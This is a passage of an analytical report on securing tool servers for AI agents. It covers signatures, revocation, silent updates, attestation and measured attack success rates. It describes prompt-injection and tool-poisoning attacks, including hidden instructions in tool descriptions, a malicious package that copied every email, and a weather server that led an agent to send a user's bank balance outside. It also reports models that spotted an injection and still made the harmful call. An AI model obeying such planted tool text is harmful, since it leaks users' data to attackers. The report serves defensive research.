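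Six days is probably too short for packages that run on the user's computer. The developer cannot renew a certificate inside a copy that somebody downloaded last month, so each copy would have to fetch a new one over the internet. A laptop that spent ten days offline would lose even the tools that only read local files.

### A clearance document with no expiry date

The admission design offers less help with withdrawing a claim, because the signed document never expires. Metere lists document expiry dates as future work, along with an online service modelled on OCSP for compromised signing keys.

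Until then, a security team that wanted to withdraw the mail server's clearance would have few choices. It could ask the server's owner to take the document down, but a dishonest owner would leave it up. It could remove its own signing key from the company's hosts, but that would also invalidate the documents of every other server approved with that key. Or it could delete the mail server's entry from the hosts' registers of permitted servers and tools, and the hosts would then refuse every call to that server and keep using the others.

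Deleting the entry works well for a company with its own hosts. In one respect it is better than any revocation method on the web, because it takes effect wherever the company does it, with no outside list to download and no message for an attacker to block. It doesn't protect other companies that accepted the same signer's document.

The reasons for abandoning OCSP on the web would matter less for Metere's planned online service if it ran inside one company. An employer can usually see which servers its staff's agents use anyway, so little privacy would be lost. Only the company's own hosts would depend on the service, so the company could tolerate refusing connections when the service didn't respond. If an outside signer ran the service for the public, it would have the same problems with privacy and outages as OCSP.

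An expiry date would conflict with Metere's practice of signing offline. If documents lasted a week, the team would have to bring out its offline key every week to re-sign them all. If they lasted three months, it would do this only four times a year, but a bad clearance could remain valid for up to three months.

### Withdrawal in the middle of a task

A browser checks a certificate when it opens a connection, and most visits to a website are short, but an agent may work with the same server for hours. AttestMCP's hosts would save time by storing the result of a certificate check for the rest of the session. If they checked for revocation only during that first check, an agent that started work at 9 a.m. could still be using a server at 9 p.m. even though the authority had revoked the server's certificate at 10 a.m.

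Enclawed avoids some of this by repeating its clearance check before every tool call, but Metere's proposed standard does not require hosts to verify the signature again for each message.

Refusing further calls also does not remove what the server has already sent. Its tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls remain in the model's context. If a description contained a hidden instruction to send invoices to an outside address, the model could still follow it using a different server with a valid certificate. AttestMCP's request for consent before data passes between servers might catch this. Otherwise the host would have to remove the withdrawn server's text or restart the task, and neither design specifies which.

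Stopping a task as soon as a claim is revoked can also do damage. Suppose an agent is moving 600 messages to a new mailbox by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the authority revokes the server's claim after 400 messages and the host stops the agent immediately, the mail is split between two mailboxes, possibly with one message in both. The agent could repair this only by calling the server that the host has just rejected. But if the host lets the agent finish, it may give the other 200 messages to a thief.

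Knowing the reason for a revocation would help the host decide whether to abandon a task, which it should do for a stolen key but not for a routine certificate replacement. But the web's certificate authorities give no reason for about half of their revocations, and without one the host would have to assume that a key was stolen. For mail, stopping is the better default, because a person can sort out a divided mailbox but cannot take back messages that a thief has read.

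Withdrawing the claim does not cancel the server's access to other services. A server that works on a mailbox kept by another company holds an access token for it, and the token remains valid after hosts stop calling the server. The user or the mailbox provider has to cancel the token separately.

### Who may revoke a server whose key is safe?

An owner whose key is stolen wants the certificate revoked and can ask for it, but an owner whose server behaves badly will object to revocation. That owner can point out that an AttestMCP certificate is still accurate, because it lists only broad features.

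An authority could still revoke it, and the shared list would carry the decision to every vendor's hosts. If the authority acted on a false complaint from a competitor, an honest developer's server could go offline for all its users within hours, and under AttestMCP the authority might itself be a competitor. Web authorities must never reverse a revocation, and under the same rule the developer would need a new certificate even after proving the complaint false. A dishonest developer could apply to another vendor's authority under a different account, much as Langley's attacker went from one web authority to the next.

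Short lifetimes would make this power harder to see. An authority that issued six-day certificates could remove a server by declining to renew its certificate, without adding anything to a revocation list or giving a reason.

The makers of host applications could instead block a server in their own products, as Google does with Chrome's list. This would protect fewer people, but a wrong decision would also harm fewer, and the developer could still reach users of other hosts. Withdrawal is simplest for an employer, which can revoke a server's clearance for internal data on suspicion alone because that permission was its own to give.

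It is therefore better in most cases for host makers and employers to handle disputes about behaviour, and for the authority to revoke certificates only for stolen keys and false identities. An authority that also wanted to revoke certificates over behaviour would have to state, when it issued them, what conduct would lead to revocation. MCP would first have to settle whether a server's declarations are hints or contracts.

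## What happens when a server's tools change after signing?

A web certificate states who controls a domain name, which can stay true for years even if the owner rewrites every page of the site. A capability claim describes the server's software, which its developers keep changing. A signer could inspect a mail server on Monday and sign an accurate claim, and an update on Friday could make that claim wrong without anyone stealing a key or lying.

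A server on the user's computer changes when the computer installs a new version of the package. The operator of a remote server can replace the program at any time, and the host will still connect to the same address and receive the same web certificate and, if the operator chooses, the same tool list.

### How often tool servers change

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 entries in MCP's official registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, packages or web addresses between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same while the text or destination behind them changed. At least half of the servers that changed made their first change on the day they first published.

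In 370 cases (4.2%), the registry name stayed the same but the web address it pointed to changed. Kraishan believes that most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor a host can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found less change. In 89 days of data on 19,099 servers, only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and about three quarters of those observed for long enough never changed. The results are compatible because Kraishan counted only servers that had published several versions, over a period of up to eleven months.

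Registry entries do not include tool definitions, so neither study shows how often the tools themselves change. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) ran 604 releases of 39 server packages and compared each release's tools with those of the one before. Across 565 updates, it found 1,197 changes to a tool's input schema and 907 new tools. The sample consists of official reference servers and popular third-party packages, so it gives no rate for tool servers in general. Much of this change is ordinary growth. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, expanded its official server from 4 tools to 24 in about a year.

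### An update that copied every email

The best-known case of a harmful update also involves Postmark's name. In September 2025, the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. A developer with no connection to Postmark had copied its published code and released it under the same name. By Koi's count, the first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The tool still delivered mail correctly, so the agent and its user saw nothing wrong.

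The clean period in this case seems to have been very short, although Koi warns of tools that stay legitimate for months before they turn harmful. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September, and The Hacker News (2025) dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. OSV's public record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. The developer deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working.

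Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the developer. It based this on guesses that 1,500 weekly downloads meant about 300 active organisations and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

A publisher's signature would not have exposed the change, because the same developer released every version and could have signed 1.0.16 with the key used for 1.0.15. A host that accepted only Postmark's signature would have refused every version, including the harmless first one. That requirement protects against impersonation, but not against an honest developer who turns dishonest or an intruder who takes over Postmark's signing key.

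Even the impersonation might have been hard to spot. Postmark had never published its MCP server on npm, so users had no genuine package there to compare with the fake. They would have needed to know that a package called postmark-mcp should carry Postmark's signature.

### Three ways to notice a change

In June 2025, three months before the postmark-mcp case, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed a remedy in *ETDI*, short for Enhanced Tool Definition Interface. The provider signs a definition of each tool, containing its name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions. Any change to the definition requires a new version and a new signature.

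When a host receives a definition, it first verifies the signature and rejects the tool if verification fails. It then looks up the version that the user last approved. If the version number is higher, the host asks the user to approve the tool again. If the number is the same, the host compares a hash of the definition with the one it stored, and asks for approval again if they differ. After each approval, it stores the new version, hash and permissions.

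ETDI's published procedure is lenient in two places. If a server changes a tool's content without changing its version number, it breaks ETDI's rules and the host logs the change as tampering, but the user can still approve it. If a server presents an older version than the approved one, the host logs a warning and leaves the decision to local policy. Without a strict policy, an attacker could bring back an old release with a known flaw.

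The hash of the tool list in Zhou's agent certificates makes the check automatic. Zhou gives each tool an entry with an identifier, a version, a hash and its permissions, and the issuer puts the entries in a standard order before hashing the whole list. Whenever the agent requests access to something, the verifier hashes the current list and allows access only if

H(current tools) = H(tools at signing).

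After any change to a server's tools, a person or organisation must authorise a new certificate. Hashing a list of ten tools takes about five microseconds, so checking for changes causes no noticeable delay.

The admission design does not track changes. Its signed document includes the server's software version, but none of the eight checks compares it with the version running. A document signed for version 2.3 would still pass after an update to 2.4. Metere leaves changes to a separate monitor, which would record each tool when the host first sees it after admission, then compare later tool lists and calls with that baseline. The monitor would store each baseline under the server's signed identity and the tool's name, so an impostor could not supply its own baseline.

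Metere leaves the monitor's builder to decide which differences matter and how to respond to them. A monitor that compares each tool with the first version it saw also cannot detect a tool that was harmful from the start, because the harmful version is the baseline.

### One edited description

Suppose the search tool on the company's mail server is described as "Finds messages by sender and date." The owner then adds "Use this tool before any other" to the description, but leaves the tool's name, inputs and code the same. The owner may mean no harm, but the model reads the new text and may start sending searches to this server that it would have sent elsewhere.

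Under ETDI, when the owner changes a signed tool, the host asks the user to approve it again, even if the version number stays the same. If someone without the owner's key made the change, the signature no longer matches and the host rejects the tool.

Under Zhou's design, the result depends on whether the tool's code is public. For an open-source tool, the hash in the tool's entry covers the source code, which normally contains the description, so the edit would end the agent's access. For a closed-source tool, the hash covers only a public descriptor, which Zhou describes as the tool's name, version and API schema (the format of the requests it accepts). Zhou does not list the plain-language description, so the edit would pass unless the owner also changed the version number or the implementer had added descriptions to the hash.

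Metere's monitor would find that the text differs from its baseline if it had recorded descriptions. The rest of the admission design would not react, because the server is still at the right address with the right clearance and the tool is still called search.

### The same description, different code

Now suppose the owner leaves the description alone and changes the code, so that search secretly keeps a copy of every message it finds.

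ETDI's host has no reason to prompt the user, because the signed definition is the same. The definition may also include a hash of the tool's API contract, which sets out the requests its underlying service accepts, but that contract hasn't changed either. Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wallpaper tool whose provider alters it to upload financial documents while still calling it version 1.0. If the provider left the definition untouched, their own comparison of definitions would miss the change, although strict limits on the tool's access to files might stop the upload.

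The monitor would miss the mail server's new behaviour too, because the tool list and the search results look the same as before.

Zhou's source-code hash can catch the change if the verifier hashes the running code. This is feasible for an open-source package on the user's computer, and it would have blocked version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp until someone authorised it. It would also have blocked each earlier, harmless version, so the person authorising the updates would still have had to find the bad line. The operator of a remote server could publish clean source code and run something else. For a closed-source tool, the hash does not cover the code.

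Zhou acknowledges the gap for closed-source tools and suggests rerunning recorded interactions to reveal changed behaviour. That could work if the change altered the output. But a search tool that began keeping copies of messages would still return the right ones, so a rerun would match the recording.

| Change to the search tool | ETDI | Zhou's manifest hash | First-seen monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
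| New description, same code | User must approve again | Access ends for an open-source tool, but may continue for a closed one | Difference found, if the baseline includes descriptions |
| Same description, new code | No reaction | Access ends only if the hash covers the running code | No reaction |

Ameur and colleagues tested changes to a tool after approval, using a staged server and a script in place of a language model. They tried several rules for when a host should ask for approval again, including one that required it after any change to a tool's definition. When the tool's behaviour changed but its definition did not, the harmful action succeeded under every rule.

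Hidden changes can also be improvements. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of DBHub, a tool server for databases. In version 0.22.2, one call could change the database even in read-only mode. Version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five test runs, although the tool's schema had not changed. A host that stayed on version 0.22.2 because it had already approved that version would have kept the flaw.

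### Tying a claim to the running code

Hardware attestation could close part of this gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which is meant to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. The processor hashes the code as it loads, then uses an attestation key to sign a report containing the hash. The manufacturer vouches for this key, so the host can check the report through a chain of certificates that starts with the manufacturer.

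For the mail server, an auditor would inspect the source code, build the program from it and record the program's hash. When a host connected, the server would send the processor's signed report of the running program's hash. The host would check the signature and compare the hash with the auditor's. If the owner had added code to copy messages, the hashes would differ. The report would also have to be fresh and tied to that connection, or the owner could forward one from another machine running the audited program.

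Zhou lists hardware attestation as one way to verify which model an agent ran, but notes that most hosted language models do not offer it. Neither ETDI nor the admission design uses hardware attestation to check a tool server's code.

An attestation report identifies the code but doesn't show whether the code is good. A processor running postmark-mcp 1.0.16, which stole email, could have produced an accurate report. Somebody still has to read the code and reread it after each update, because every new version has a new hash.

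The report may also leave out things that affect the program's behaviour. If the mail server reads a forwarding address from a settings file, and the hash covers only the program, the owner could redirect mail without changing the hash. If the audited program sends messages to a separate translation service, its report does not cover what that service keeps.

The method depends on the attestation key staying secret. In the 2025 TEE.fail work, researchers with physical access to the hardware extracted attestation keys from fully patched systems. Someone with such a key could sign a report for code that was not running, much as the intruder at DigiNotar obtained valid signatures on false certificates.

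The operator of a tool server may own the machine it runs on, which makes physical access an easy condition to meet. The operator is also the person whose honesty the attestation report is supposed to check. Attestation is more convincing when the server runs in a large cloud company's data centre, where the operator has no physical access to the hardware, but the host then has to trust the cloud company and its staff.

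### The cost of asking again

A strict host would ask for approval very often. Ameur and colleagues calculated that their 565 updates would have needed 2,004 approvals if the host had asked whenever a tool's input schema or description changed. The 907 new tools would have needed approval as well, whatever rule the host used.

Updates to the official reference servers needed about one approval for every three releases, while updates to the third-party servers needed about eight per release. A host could combine the approvals for each release into one question, but the user would then have more to read at once.

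If the host ignored descriptions and asked only about input schemas, the total would fall to 1,197, but the host would miss the edit to the mail server's search tool.

Ameur and colleagues propose a more selective rule, which requires approval for a change only if it might let an agent do something through a tool's inputs that it could not do before. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, added an input for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the commands. Old calls still worked, but a safety restriction written for one shell might fail in another. The rule would require approval for this change, but not for one that only narrowed an input.

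This rule would have triggered 645 approval requests, about a third as many as the strictest rule. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the changes it would have caught gave the agent new or wider control over something important, such as where data goes. The rule shares a weakness with the schema-only rule, which is that it accepts edited descriptions without requesting approval.

Existing software mostly has the opposite problem. Ameur and colleagues examined eight MCP clients and security scanners and found that six did not ask for approval again when a tool's inputs became broader. They could not determine what the other two did.

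Their totals are counts of questions, not measures of how people would answer them. Someone who has approved fifteen harmless updates has little reason to study the sixteenth. If ThaiCERT's upload date is right, a user who installed every release of postmark-mcp would have faced about fifteen questions in two days. Even careful reading might not have helped, because the harmful line was in the code, which a question about the tool's definition would not have shown.

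Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible because each operation takes less than 100 microseconds of computing time. But Zhou's rules also require a person or organisation to authorise every change. If each review took ten minutes, the 520 reviews would take about 87 hours a year.

Zhou suggests reducing the number of new certificates by approving a range of versions in advance, such as any 2.x release of a web search tool. This saves work because new releases in the range aren't reviewed. Approving every 1.x release of postmark-mcp this way would have let in version 1.0.16.

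It makes more sense for a few skilled reviewers to examine each change on behalf of many users. Bharti counted about 39 changed descriptions a day across the whole official registry, few enough for a small team to read. Bharti also found that reviewers should respond to each change as it happens, because rechecking only the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would catch about a fifth of the later description changes among servers they already knew. But registry descriptions are at most 100 characters long, and reviewing code takes far longer.

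The registry could make such reviews easier. Kraishan recommends that it store each version's tool definitions and publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form. A host could then show a reviewer only the sentence that changed. Kraishan also wants a server's move to a new address to require the user's consent.

Waiting before installing an update can also help. The public record of postmark-mcp appeared nine days after the harmful version, so users who waited two weeks would have avoided that version, as long as other people had installed it and somebody had examined it. The same wait would also delay security fixes such as DBHub's. Users of a remote server cannot delay updates, because the operator decides when the code changes.

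## Does a valid signature make a tool server safe to use?

Even if the mail server has a genuine signature and its tools have not changed since the signer approved them, a user would still want to know whether connecting to it is likely to cause harm. Web users face a similar question with phishing sites, which imitate a bank or a shop to collect passwords and usually have valid certificates.

### Phishing sites with certificates

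The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, tracked how many phishing sites had certificates. Its *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) put the share using HTTPS at 83%, after a steady rise over several years. By 2023 Google was warning that "nearly all phishing sites use HTTPS", as quoted in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*.

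*PhiShark2026* (Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,387 scans of phishing pages from April to August 2026 with 34,115 scans of ordinary pages. It recorded a certificate in 95.4% of the phishing scans and 98.6% of the ordinary ones, but did not report how many of the certificates a browser would accept.

With rates this close, a certificate says almost nothing about a site's honesty. If 1 site in 100 is a phishing site, and a browser finds that a site has a certificate, the chance that it is phishing is

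(0.01 × 0.954) / (0.01 × 0.954 + 0.99 × 0.986) ≈ 0.97%.

The certificate has lowered the risk from 1% to 0.97%. The age of the domain was much more informative. Among sites with their own domains and a known creation date, 21.0% of the phishing domains were at most a week old, while 91.5% of the ordinary ones were more than five years old. (The ordinary sites came from a ranking of the top ten million domains, which favours established ones.)

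Certificates still serve their narrow purpose against phishing, because they force a phisher to use a different address from the bank's and hope nobody notices.

### What users noticed

Extended-validation (EV) web certificates name a legal organisation as well as a web address, and browsers used to display that name beside the address. Customers were supposed to notice if their bank's name was missing.

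Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this on Chrome users in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the organisation's name from a random 1% of users and still showed it to another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group. Users who relied on the name should have hesitated when it disappeared, but users submitted 43.45 forms per 100 visits to EV pages with the name and 43.49 without it. They accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved credit card 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it.

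Neither difference was statistically significant. Users did click less often on the part of the address bar where the name had been. Of the 20 most visited EV sites, one had a drop in visits that was unlikely to be due to chance.

This experiment simulated a copy of a site that was perfect except for the missing EV name. In a separate survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country beside the company's name. The wrong country had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in, and at most 8% of any group mentioned it.

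People read too much into the padlock, the icon that browsers showed for any valid certificate. In *It builds trust with the customers*, von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark asked 1,880 American Chrome users what the padlock meant. Only 11% gave just the correct answer, that the connection was secure. About half (51%) thought it meant they could safely enter data on the site. The paper also cites an experiment in which more people clicked on phishing links or typed passwords into phishing sites when they could see signs of HTTPS. Google has since replaced Chrome's padlock with a neutral icon, after a trial that Panditrao, O'Brien and Stark announced for the Chrome team.

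If a host put a "verified" badge beside signed tool servers, some users would probably not notice when it was missing, and others would probably take it to mean that the server was safe. Thompson and colleagues recommend active warnings, such as one that fills the page, over passive signs of approval. A host can go further and refuse unsigned servers, which doesn't depend on users noticing anything.

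Signed software has the same limits as signed websites. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, installed Windows drivers validly signed with the keys of two Taiwanese hardware companies. Criminals have also obtained signing certificates in the names of companies they had set up or impersonated. These signatures are mathematically sound, so checking the signature alone finds nothing wrong.

### AttestMCP's experiment

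Maloyan and Namiot measured how often attacks on agents succeeded with and without AttestMCP. Of their 847 attack scenarios, they adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing collections of prompt-injection tests, and wrote 137 aimed at MCP itself. Four of the five tool servers handled files, code repositories, databases and workplace messages, and the fifth was built to misbehave. The three language models were from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B.

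The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded when tools were connected directly to the model, when the same tools were connected through MCP, and when AttestMCP was then added to the client.

| Attack type | Without MCP | Ordinary MCP | With AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in a file or other data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Harmful content in a tool's reply | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
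| One server making the agent misuse another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| False prompts sent through sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

AttestMCP cut the overall success rate of attacks by about three quarters. Maloyan and Namiot attribute most of the remaining successes to harmful text in data the agent had good reason to fetch, and they think no protocol can prevent these attacks.

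The overall figures don't quite fit the rest of the table. Any mix of the four attack types that averages 52.8% on ordinary MCP would average at least 13.8% with AttestMCP, slightly more than the reported 12.4%. The 12.4% must come from a different mix of attacks or from an error.

The added delay was also small. The median was 8.3 milliseconds, about half of it spent validating a certificate, and 99% of messages were delayed by at most 21.7 milliseconds.

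### Which part did the work?

AttestMCP combines signed certificates with authenticated messages, labels on sampling requests and barriers between servers. Maloyan and Namiot tested all of these together, so their experiment cannot show how much the certificates contributed. Repeating it with only the certificates switched off would measure their contribution.

The certificates probably did little to stop harmful instructions in a file, because an honest file server with a valid certificate would still deliver the file and the model would read the same text. Yet the success rate for these attacks fell from 47.8% to 18.4%, probably because of another part of the design, perhaps the barrier that stops an agent from passing data to a second server. Certificates could have helped more against sampling requests that they do not list, but the new labels on those requests could also explain the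 drop in successful sampling attacks.

The barriers clearly matter, because the danger grows with the number of servers. With one hostile server among five, attacks on ordinary MCP succeeded 78.3% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot tested three settings for the barrier and also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete:

| When data would pass between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
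|---|---|---|
| The host allows it | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The host asks the user first | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| The host forbids it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The AttestMCP paper describes asking the user as the default. But it reports that attacks between servers succeeded 8.7% of the time under the full design, the same figure as under a total ban. If the main experiment used the ban, the low success rate came with the loss of about a third of the ordinary tasks. If it used the default, the other parts of AttestMCP would have to account for the fall from 31.7% to 8.7%, and the exact match with the ban would be a coincidence.

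Neither barrier needs a signature. Maloyan and Namiot also tried instructing the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This reduced the attack success rate from 61.3% to 47.2%, making it much less effective than an enforced barrier.

The results also assume that users read every permission request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) demonstrated the risk by altering a sample weather server so that it led the agent to fetch the user's bank balance from a separate banking server and send it to an outside address. The host, Claude Desktop, asked for permission before each call, including the one that sent the balance. The requests looked like part of the service because the weather server had presented the bank data as a way to give advice suited to the user's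 budget.

Croce and South played the user themselves and accepted every request, so their demonstration shows that consent can fail but not how often. They recommend signing servers, among other measures. But an AttestMCP certificate would not have revealed the problem. The weather server openly offered the tool that sent the data, so its certificate would have listed "tools".

Maloyan and Namiot did not test attackers who knew about AttestMCP and tried to get around it. Such attackers could focus on the harm a single approved server can do, which the design does not try to prevent. The experiment is good evidence that AttestMCP as a whole stops many known attacks on 2024 models, but weak evidence that the signatures themselves contribute much.

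### The admission design's 41,403 refusals

Metere tested whether the admission design follows its own rules. The first tests included 31 altered tool names and 12 faulty documents, all hostile inputs written by a language model. The host refused all of them and accepted the two valid documents that were also tested.

Metere then ran a much larger test with Llama 3.2, a small language model, on a local machine. In 1,500 rounds for each task, the model invented tool names that might get past the host's list and forged documents that might pass the signature check. This produced 27,025 distinct names and 14,378 distinct documents. The host refused all of them, and no refused tool call reached the network.

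These large numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The host accepts only exact matches with its list, so it treats a name with an added capital letter, an extra space or a lookalike character as a different name. Once the comparison has handled a few awkward cases correctly, thousands more add little evidence. Likewise, the forgeries could not succeed without a trusted private key. Metere also notes that the outcome does not depend on how clever the model is.

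The tests still help find programming mistakes, such as a comparison that ignores capital letters. Metere also connected the software to Google's real Gmail server, where the host sent a permitted call and blocked one not on its list.

None of the 41,403 inputs came from an approved server that behaved badly. The mail server that secretly copies messages would present a genuine document and a permitted tool name, and the test would correctly count it as admitted. Metere counted broken rules, while Maloyan and Namiot counted successful attacks, so the admission design's perfect record cannot be compared with AttestMCP's 12.4%.

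### Attacks on 2026 models

Some newer models resist poisoned tool descriptions much better than others. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 18 models in 12 setups. Eleven setups used frameworks (code libraries for building agents), and one called a model directly. In each test, the agent connected to an honest server and a hostile one, and could access a folder containing a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, while the hostile server tried to make the agent reveal the secret, usually through instructions in a tool's description.

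The tests used 45 attack scenarios in 9,720 combinations and ran from 22 to 24 July 2026. An attack counted as successful if the agent made a call that served the attacker, or if the attacker's machine received a request. Excluding errors and skipped runs, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded. In 255 of the 2,113 successes, the secret reached the attacker's machine. The 255 figure understates the danger, because many of the other calls went to tools on the hostile server that only recorded the call without forwarding any data.

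The attack success rate depended mostly on the model. It was 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4% for GPT-5.5, 43.7% for Mistral Large 3 and 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 failed ten times, and in four of those cases it identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

The overall attack success rate of 22.9% is less than half of the 52.8% that Maloyan and Namiot measured on ordinary MCP, but the two studies used different attacks and different definitions of success, so the difference does not show a trend. Still, five of the 18 models in the 2026 study, with no added defence, had attack success rates below the 12.4% that AttestMCP achieved with 2024 models. AttestMCP might therefore help users of those five models less than its own experiment suggests, though users of Nova Pro would still have much to gain.

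A newer or more capable model is not a reliable solution. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites MCPTox, an earlier benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. Shaikh and Montaruli found that Anthropic's latest models did far better than their predecessors, but attacks on Mistral Large 3 succeeded twice as often as those on Mistral Large 2. Their scenarios came from published techniques, so some models may have seen similar attacks in training and may do worse against new ones.

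The frameworks offered little protection. Attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time in nine of the 12 setups, and none inspected tool descriptions for harmful instructions. AG2, which rarely completed the outgoing calls the attacks needed, had the lowest rate, 4.6%. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of such problems to four organisations, which rejected them all. Microsoft replied that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted. AutoGen users therefore have to decide which servers to trust, and signatures could help them.

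Shaikh and Montaruli recommend signing tool definitions but did not test whether this helps. If the host had accepted any publisher's signature, the hostile server's owner could have signed the poisoned descriptions, with the same results. If the host had accepted only servers approved by the user's company, it would have refused the hostile server before any model read its descriptions. Nova Pro would then have been as safe from that server as Fable 5, as long as the company had not approved the server by mistake.

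### What a signature adds

Signatures would make tool servers harder to impersonate, as certificates do for banks. A signature can also identify someone to hold responsible. After an incident, the mail server's users could show which key had signed the claim, and the authority could tell investigators who had applied for it and reject that person's next application. This works well if the signer is the company's own security team or a business with verified papers, but poorly if the authority checked only a registry account created the day before.

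Refusing unknown servers could prevent more harm, but only if signers turn down harmful servers more often than honest ones. Suppose, as with the phishing sites, that 1 in 100 servers submitted for signing is harmful. An authority that checks only identity might sign 95% of the harmful servers and 95% of the honest ones, in which case 1% of the signed servers would still be harmful. If a reviewer inspected the servers, and approved only 20% of the harmful ones and 95% of the honest ones, the share would fall to

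(0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.21%.

The signature is the same in both cases, and the improvement comes entirely from the inspection. The signature lets hosts rely on the reviewer's work without inspecting the server themselves.

A simple inspection would achieve much less. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for suspicious wording, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. If a signer relied on this scanner alone and it performed equally well on real servers, about 0.6% of the signed servers would be harmful.
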